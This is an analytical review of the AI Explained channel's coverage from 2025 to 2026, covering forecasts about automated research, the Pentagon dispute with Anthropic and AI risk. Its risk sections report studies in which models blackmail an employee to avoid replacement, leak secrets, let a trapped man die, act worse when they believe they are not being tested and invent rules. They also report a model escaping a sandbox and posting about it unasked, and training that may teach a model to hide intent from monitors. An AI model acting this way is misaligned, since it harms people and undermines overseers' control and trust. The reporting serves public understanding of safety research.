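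Philip was still cautious in April 2026. OpenAI had tested GPT-5.5 on 41 real bugs from its own research. The model solved about half, which was no clear improvement on earlier models. On problems that had taken about a day, its success rate was around 6%. Philip concluded that AI was making incremental gains in the most lucrative fields, and that no lab had yet shown a beneficial discovery even a hundredth as important as a cure for Alzheimer's, though he said they "soon might".

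By autumn, automated AI research had become a main subject of his coverage. In his notes on the September video about Claude Opus 5.5, he writes that the labs both warn about it and promise it. He jokingly titled his November video on Claude Fable 5.2 "The Self-Improvement Loop Keeps Loopin'", which suggests he thinks the loop is running but doesn't indicate how fast he thinks it is.

The companies have been more definite. According to the newsletter *monday ai radar 23*, Anthropic says it could fully automate AI research as early as the start of 2027, and OpenAI expects to do so by March 2028. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark is slightly less optimistic. In *Import AI 455* (2026), he put the chance at 60% or more by the end of 2028. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, Anthropic also reports that Claude writes 80% of its code, up from less than 5% before its coding tool came out. That is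 a big change, but coding is only part of research. If coding took half of a researcher's time and AI reduced that to nothing, research would go only twice as fast, because the other half would take as long as before. Philip's 2025 question about which results a computer can check is still the right one to ask about these forecasts.

### Where Philip stands, and whether he is "hype-free"

Philip believes that AI smarter than people is coming, and he distrusts most of what both its sellers and critics say about it. In the Apple video, he described language models as "swiftly catching up on human performance across almost all text-based domains" and said they produce falsehoods fluently. In November 2025, he wrote in Signal to Noise that AGI and a stock-market crash might arrive together, because cheap Chinese models could turn AI into a commodity.

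His emphasis has changed more than this position. In 2024, with SimpleBench and his Freethink essay, he focused on what models couldn't do. In 2025 he focused more on what they could do with tools and automatic checks. When progress seemed to slow that October, he argued in *Did you miss these 2 AI stories?* that companies were using their computing power for money-making products instead of better models. He hoped this would soon change, and a month later Gemini 3 Pro raised the SimpleBench record by 14 points. In early 2026 he concentrated on cost and uneven ability, and since August he has concentrated on automated research and the control of AI. The podcast's description, like the SimpleBench site, was slow to reflect these changes, and in autumn 2026 it still advertised "the remaining gap" between models and people.

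The excitable titles count against the "hype-free" label, though much of the excitement comes from quotations. Summify lists eight videos by AI Explained from 27 August to 10 November 2026, and five of the titles quote someone else's dramatic words, such as "AGI in 2026" and "Inevitable". Quoting is fair reporting when the speaker runs an AI company, but it also lets Philip use an exciting title without endorsing it. His titles that spring were plainer, and several described the video as just a breakdown or a list of highlights. The news became more alarming after that, which accounts for some of the difference.

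Few of his predictions are precise enough to check. He expected Opus 4 to set a SimpleBench record of "maybe around 60%". If it did, the record lasted two weeks at most, because an updated Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 62.4% in early June. He made a bolder forecast at the end of the AlphaEvolve video, calling it "almost inevitable" that Google would have the most intelligent models 18 months later. For a while he looked right, as Google's models held the SimpleBench record from June 2025 until Claude Fable 5 took it a year later. But on 18 November 2026, the day before the 18 months ended, the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Google's newest model third, behind Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

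## How the channel reports on AI risk

Most of what Philip reports about the dangers of AI comes from the companies that build it. In June 2025, Anthropic published a study that needed more explanation than most because the models in it had resorted to blackmail.

### Blackmail, and whether models want anything

Anthropic's researchers gave models from several companies access to the email of invented firms. They threatened to replace the model, or made the firm's plans conflict with the goal they had given it. Philip describes one example in *When Will AI Models Blackmail You, and Why?* (2025). Claude, which has been told to advance American interests, reads that a model with a more global focus will replace it. It works out from hints in other emails that Kyle, the employee responsible, is having an affair. The chief executive and the board can't be reached for ten hours. Claude writes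 out its reasoning, which the researchers have falsely told it nobody will see. It considers accepting the shutdown or talking to Kyle, then sends him an email hinting that it could expose him.

Blackmail was the most common response. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash resorted to it 95 to 96% of the time, according to the podcast SuperDataScience. The upper figure appears in the headline of a news report, *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025). DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, blackmailed people almost 80% of the time to protect American interests, which Philip took as a sign that the behaviour wasn't specific to one company's models.

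Models still misbehaved when they had only part of the motive. They blackmailed Kyle even when their replacement would share all their goals. When the firm's goals conflicted with theirs but nobody threatened to replace them, some leaked the firm's secrets to a rival. In the most extreme version, which the researchers called extremely contrived, Kyle was trapped and running out of oxygen, and most models were willing to cancel the alert that would have saved him.

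In *AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself*, the legal scholar Salib (2025) described essentially every model tested as willing to attempt blackmail. His title also suggests a motive, but Philip spent much of his video arguing against assuming one. He said language models should be presumed to want nothing. They continue a text in the way their training data makes most likely, and that data is full of people lying and blackmailing each other. He compared the scenario to Chekhov's gun, the principle that a gun mentioned in a story should go off later. A model that reads about an affair and an absent chief executive may treat both as clues to what happens next. SimpleBench had exposed a similar weakness, as models often assume that irrelevant details matter.

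Some of the results fit this explanation well. The models gave many different reasons for blackmail, and some invented rules to justify it. Claude Sonnet sometimes wrote to Kyle's wife, citing a company policy that didn't exist. The researchers had to leave six models out of the oxygen test because those models let Kyle die even when he posed no threat to them. That behaviour looks more like confusion than self-defence.

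The results on test awareness are harder to reconcile with the idea that the model was simply finishing a story. Philip had planned a video on how often models realise they are being tested, but scrapped that version when he saw the figures. Opus 4 blackmailed Kyle 55% of the time when it stated that the scenario was real, and only 6.5% when it stated that it was being evaluated. If it was finishing a story, one might expect more blackmail when it recognised the story as fiction. Philip replied that a model predicting how an AI under evaluation would behave would predict good behaviour. That is possible, but an explanation that fits both results is hard to test.

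He also asked why a model with a secret plan to protect itself would blackmail only 55% of the time. This argument is weaker, because models usually generate text with some randomness, and people with strong desires don't always act on them either. Anthropic's researchers left the question more open. They suspected a combination of causes, possibly including an inherent desire for self-preservation, faulty reasoning about the company's interests, and suspicion of the set-up. A better test of Philip's idea would be to hide the affair among dozens of equally scandalous details. If the model blackmailed mainly because it sensed that the affair must matter to the plot, blackmail should become much rarer.

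Philip thought that if training leads a model to blackmail people, that is a safety problem whether or not the model wants to do it. Anthropic made a similar point in a footnote, writing that role-playing would still count as misalignment.

He was doubtful about the available remedies. Telling models not to endanger people or use private affairs as leverage reduced the blackmail without stopping it. Monitoring models as they work might help, but he wondered how well a monitor would do if it was much less capable than the model it watched. He endorsed Anthropic's advice to require human approval for irreversible actions, limit the information a model can see, and be careful about telling it to pursue a goal strongly.

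He concluded from this that if companies have to keep people checking what AI agents do, office workers won't lose their jobs as quickly as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had predicted. This holds only if companies actually do the checking. Philip also said that most actions at work have irreversible consequences, which seems doubtful because so much office work consists of drafts.

His opening claim that every model viewers had heard of would resort to blackmail if threatened was also too broad. OpenAI's o3 was at first confused about the scenario and mostly wrote emails in the name of an employee called Todd. After the researchers cleared up the confusion, it resorted to blackmail only 9% of the time. Philip gave both details near the end of the video and left viewers to decide whether they were reassuring.

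### The Pentagon and the dropped pledge

By February 2026, concerns about AI risk included what people might do with a model as well as what it might do by itself. Anthropic supplied AI to the US military but refused to let it be used for lethal autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon demanded almost unrestricted use and gave the company until 27 February to agree. Donald Trump then designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label the United States usually reserves for Chinese or Russian firms, according to Chatham House's *AI wars* (2026).

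Philip published his first video on the dispute, *Deadline Day for Autonomous AI Weapons & Mass Surveillance*, on the day of the deadline. Its notes divide the story into five "twists". The first two are that the Pentagon had reportedly already accepted a contract with Anthropic that excluded both disputed uses, and that its own directives already required human judgement in the use of weapons and limited the collection of data on Americans. The third is the contradiction between the government's threats to shut Anthropic out as a security risk and to use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply a version of Claude without the safeguards.

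Philip spent the most time on the fourth twist, nearly six of the video's 14 minutes. According to Summify's *Deadline Day for Autonomous AI Weapons & Mass Surveillance*, it concerned the reliability of AI systems more than ethics. An AI agent can do well on a benchmark and still leak data or misbehave after a small change to its instructions. In war, a good average score doesn't help the people harmed by a mistake. But an objection based on reliability no longer applies once the systems become reliable, and it is less useful against mass surveillance, which becomes more dangerous the better it works.

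The last development Philip covered was less flattering to Anthropic. That same month, the company had dropped a central promise from its responsible scaling policy, which sets out when it will train and release powerful models. It had promised to train a model only if it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. Its co-founder Jared Kaplan explained that such promises made less sense while competitors were moving ahead quickly. Philip included this on the day when Anthropic was attracting the most sympathy for resisting pressure, and many people would have left it out. The two decisions can be reconciled, since refusing a customer is different from refusing to compete, but citing competition as a reason to change one safety commitment made Anthropic's other commitments look less secure.

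The US military reportedly used Anthropic's AI in air strikes on Iran the day after the Pentagon declared the company a risk (WBUR, 2026). Philip returned to the dispute on 6 March, giving it about half of a video named after GPT-5.4. He suggested in his notes that the rapid releases might be distracting people from other news. He also linked to material that was awkward for both companies, including a leaked memo in which Amodei attacked OpenAI's own agreement with the Pentagon, Anthropic's later apology, and a 2024 report that OpenAI was already working with the military on cybersecurity.

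He had written about the wider problem in *How AI is being drafted for a digital cold war*, a Freethink essay that also appears on his Big Think page. Armies have always used new technology, he argues, but truly intelligent AI would be "a different beast entirely". He sees the world drifting towards AI systems that serve "under national flags" in a contest between rival states. Philip wants more people to know about this, "whether or not it can or should be opposed". He describes the trend in alarming terms but does not say whether anyone should resist it.

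### Claude Mythos and its 244 pages

In response to Anthropic's April report on Claude Mythos, Philip again discussed what a model could do. Anthropic chose to use Mythos in a defensive cybersecurity programme with "a limited set of partners" instead of releasing it publicly.

The reason for this caution, according to the report, was that Mythos had found thousands of serious security flaws across the major operating systems and web browsers. One flaw in the OpenBSD operating system had gone unnoticed for 27 years and let an attacker crash a server with two pieces of data. Flaws in Linux let a user with no permissions take control of a machine. Nicholas Carlini, a leading security researcher, said that with Mythos he had found more bugs in a few weeks than in the rest of his career.

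According to Summify's *Claude Mythos*, Philip treated these findings as a real change. Five months earlier, he had covered Anthropic's account of hackers using Claude to attack government agencies, and one of his chapter headings was about the AI hacker's hallucinations. Mythos lowered the skill an attacker would need. People with little training could use it to find and exploit software flaws, though it still needed an expert's help to produce a plausible plan for a biological or chemical catastrophe. Philip worried most that if people take longer to repair their software than companies take to build the next model, defenders will fall further behind with every release.

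He was also careful about how much of the report to believe. A chart of successful attacks looked less dramatic without a few bugs that Mythos had exploited repeatedly. Staff said Mythos made them four times as productive at coding, but Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace of AI progress would take about a fortyfold gain, because computing power also limits progress. When Anthropic followed up early stories of major research contributions by Mythos, it found mostly competent work on ideas that people had supplied.

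The findings on alignment were mixed. Mythos was much less willing than earlier models to help people with harmful requests. But when researchers made up the start of a conversation in which it had already gone along with such a request, it was more than twice as likely as Claude Opus to continue. In another test, they asked it to escape from a sandbox (a sealed-off computer environment) and notify a researcher. It escaped, gained access to the internet and sent the message, but it also posted details of the escape on obscure public websites, apparently without being asked.

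In 29% of cases, Mythos considered the possibility that it was being tested, and it behaved more dangerously when researchers suppressed that awareness. Its good results may therefore make it look safer than it is. Opus 4 had shown the same pattern in the blackmail study ten months earlier.

Philip also drew attention to an error that let the program rewarding good answers see the model's written reasoning in 8% of one stage of training. Researchers read that reasoning to catch bad intentions, so if training rewards a model for reasoning that looks harmless, the model may learn to write harmless reasoning and still do the harmful thing. Philip returned to this subject in his notes on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's September model, and warned that researchers were losing their ability to monitor its reasoning.

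Some of his other choices were more entertaining than important. He compared Mythos to the AI in the film *Her*, which outgrows human company, because Mythos tried to end conversations with copies of itself. He also reported that strengthening the model's internal signals for peacefulness made it more destructive, while strengthening those for frustration made it less destructive. This is a useful warning to anyone who expects a calmer model to be safer, though it is weak evidence of whether Mythos feels anything.

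According to Summify, Philip suggested that the power of Mythos might be linked to Anthropic's dealings with the government. Anthropic had made the model available to its own staff on 24 February, the day the Pentagon began moving to ban the company as a supplier. The shared date is weak evidence of a link. Video Highlight's *Claude Mythos*, another machine-written summary, ends with his concern that large technology companies would get the best models before everyone else.

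The public waited about two months, until Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June along with Claude Fable 5, a public version with safeguards, according to DeepLearning.AI's newsletter *Behold Mythos!* (2026). Export controls then forced the company to suspend both models for several weeks, Fortune (2026) reported. Philip had worried about companies deciding who could use the most powerful models, and by the summer the US government was also making those decisions.

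### The autumn of warnings

From late August 2026, nearly every video was about control. The 27 August video covered two reports on a swarm of AI agents, one by OpenAI and the other by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Philip wrote in his notes that the "deeper story" was how people are making AI. The previous video was about a secret message board where swarms of agents left notes that future versions read.

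On 4 September he published "GPT 6 Astra, so good even OpenAI are worried". Three days earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had written, "AI is getting extremely capable; no one fully understands the consequences of this" (Axios, *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). "Worried" is a reasonable description of his statement, although OpenAI was also advertising the model as the most intelligent and aligned in the world.

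In the video of 16 September, Philip asked what AI researchers had seen before they demanded to "pace" AI. The word probably comes from "Pacing the Frontier", a letter that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed by the end of July, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In his notes, Philip refers to louder calls in the previous few days. Two of these are easy to identify, and both appear in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" to anyone who has grasped the stakes. Two days later, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced that he was leaving Anthropic.

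"Demand" is a little strong for the letter. Fortune quotes it as saying that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", and the signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop them. That is a more modest request than asking for a slowdown now. Philip's approach was still useful, because he organised the video around six trends the researchers were watching and included reports of actual incidents, so viewers could compare the warnings with the evidence behind them.

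The title of 12 October, "AI Labs Warn Race Makes Breach 'Inevitable'", doesn't identify which lab used the word "inevitable" or what kind of breach it meant. The warning resembles the argument Axios described in July, when many people in the industry thought a slowdown might soon be necessary but no company could risk slowing down alone. A company that calls a breach inevitable may be sincere, but it is also excusing itself in advance by implying that no particular company would be to blame.

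In a title on 2 November, Philip put "We may release models we can't control" in quotation marks, followed by the names of Amodei and Altman. The title doesn't make clear which of them said it or whether it is a paraphrase. That matters because the sentence goes much further than Altman's September remark. Someone who doesn't understand all the consequences of a technology may still be able to switch it off, whereas a chief executive who expects to release a model he can't control is describing something he would choose to do.

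### Risk, racing and regulation

Philip takes the risk of losing control of AI seriously, and he doesn't think a model would need feelings or a hidden plan for that to happen. In the blackmail video, he said that nobody had a watertight way of preventing the problem and that it wasn't going away soon. He didn't estimate the chance of a catastrophe in the video, and he pointed out that Anthropic knew of no such blackmail outside tests.

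Philip is openly sceptical of racing China to develop AI. In January 2025, an issue of Signal to Noise credited to the channel and the technology writer Ben Dickson summed up Amodei's position as "Beat China with Self-Improving AI" and added "no red flags there". A year later, Philip made a whole video about Amodei's essay on the future of AI, including its warning that China might use AI to build a totalitarian state. He linked to a counterargument from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and to a forum post arguing that Anthropic is untrustworthy unless its governance changes. He evidently doubts that a race led by a company he respects would be safe, but he hasn't explained what the United States should do if China won't slow down.

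His position on regulation is the hardest to find. He has covered the subject since 2023, when *Governing Superintelligence* examined the leading labs' plans for living alongside AI far more capable than people. But his recommendations in the blackmail video are for people who use AI models, not for governments, and he ends the Pentagon video by asking viewers to weigh privacy against security and national power. In his essay on AI and war, Philip writes that few people want to discuss governance or policy unless something truly urgent is happening. More than 1,200 people inside the AI companies have now said that something truly urgent is happening, so this is a good time for him to tell viewers which policies he would support.
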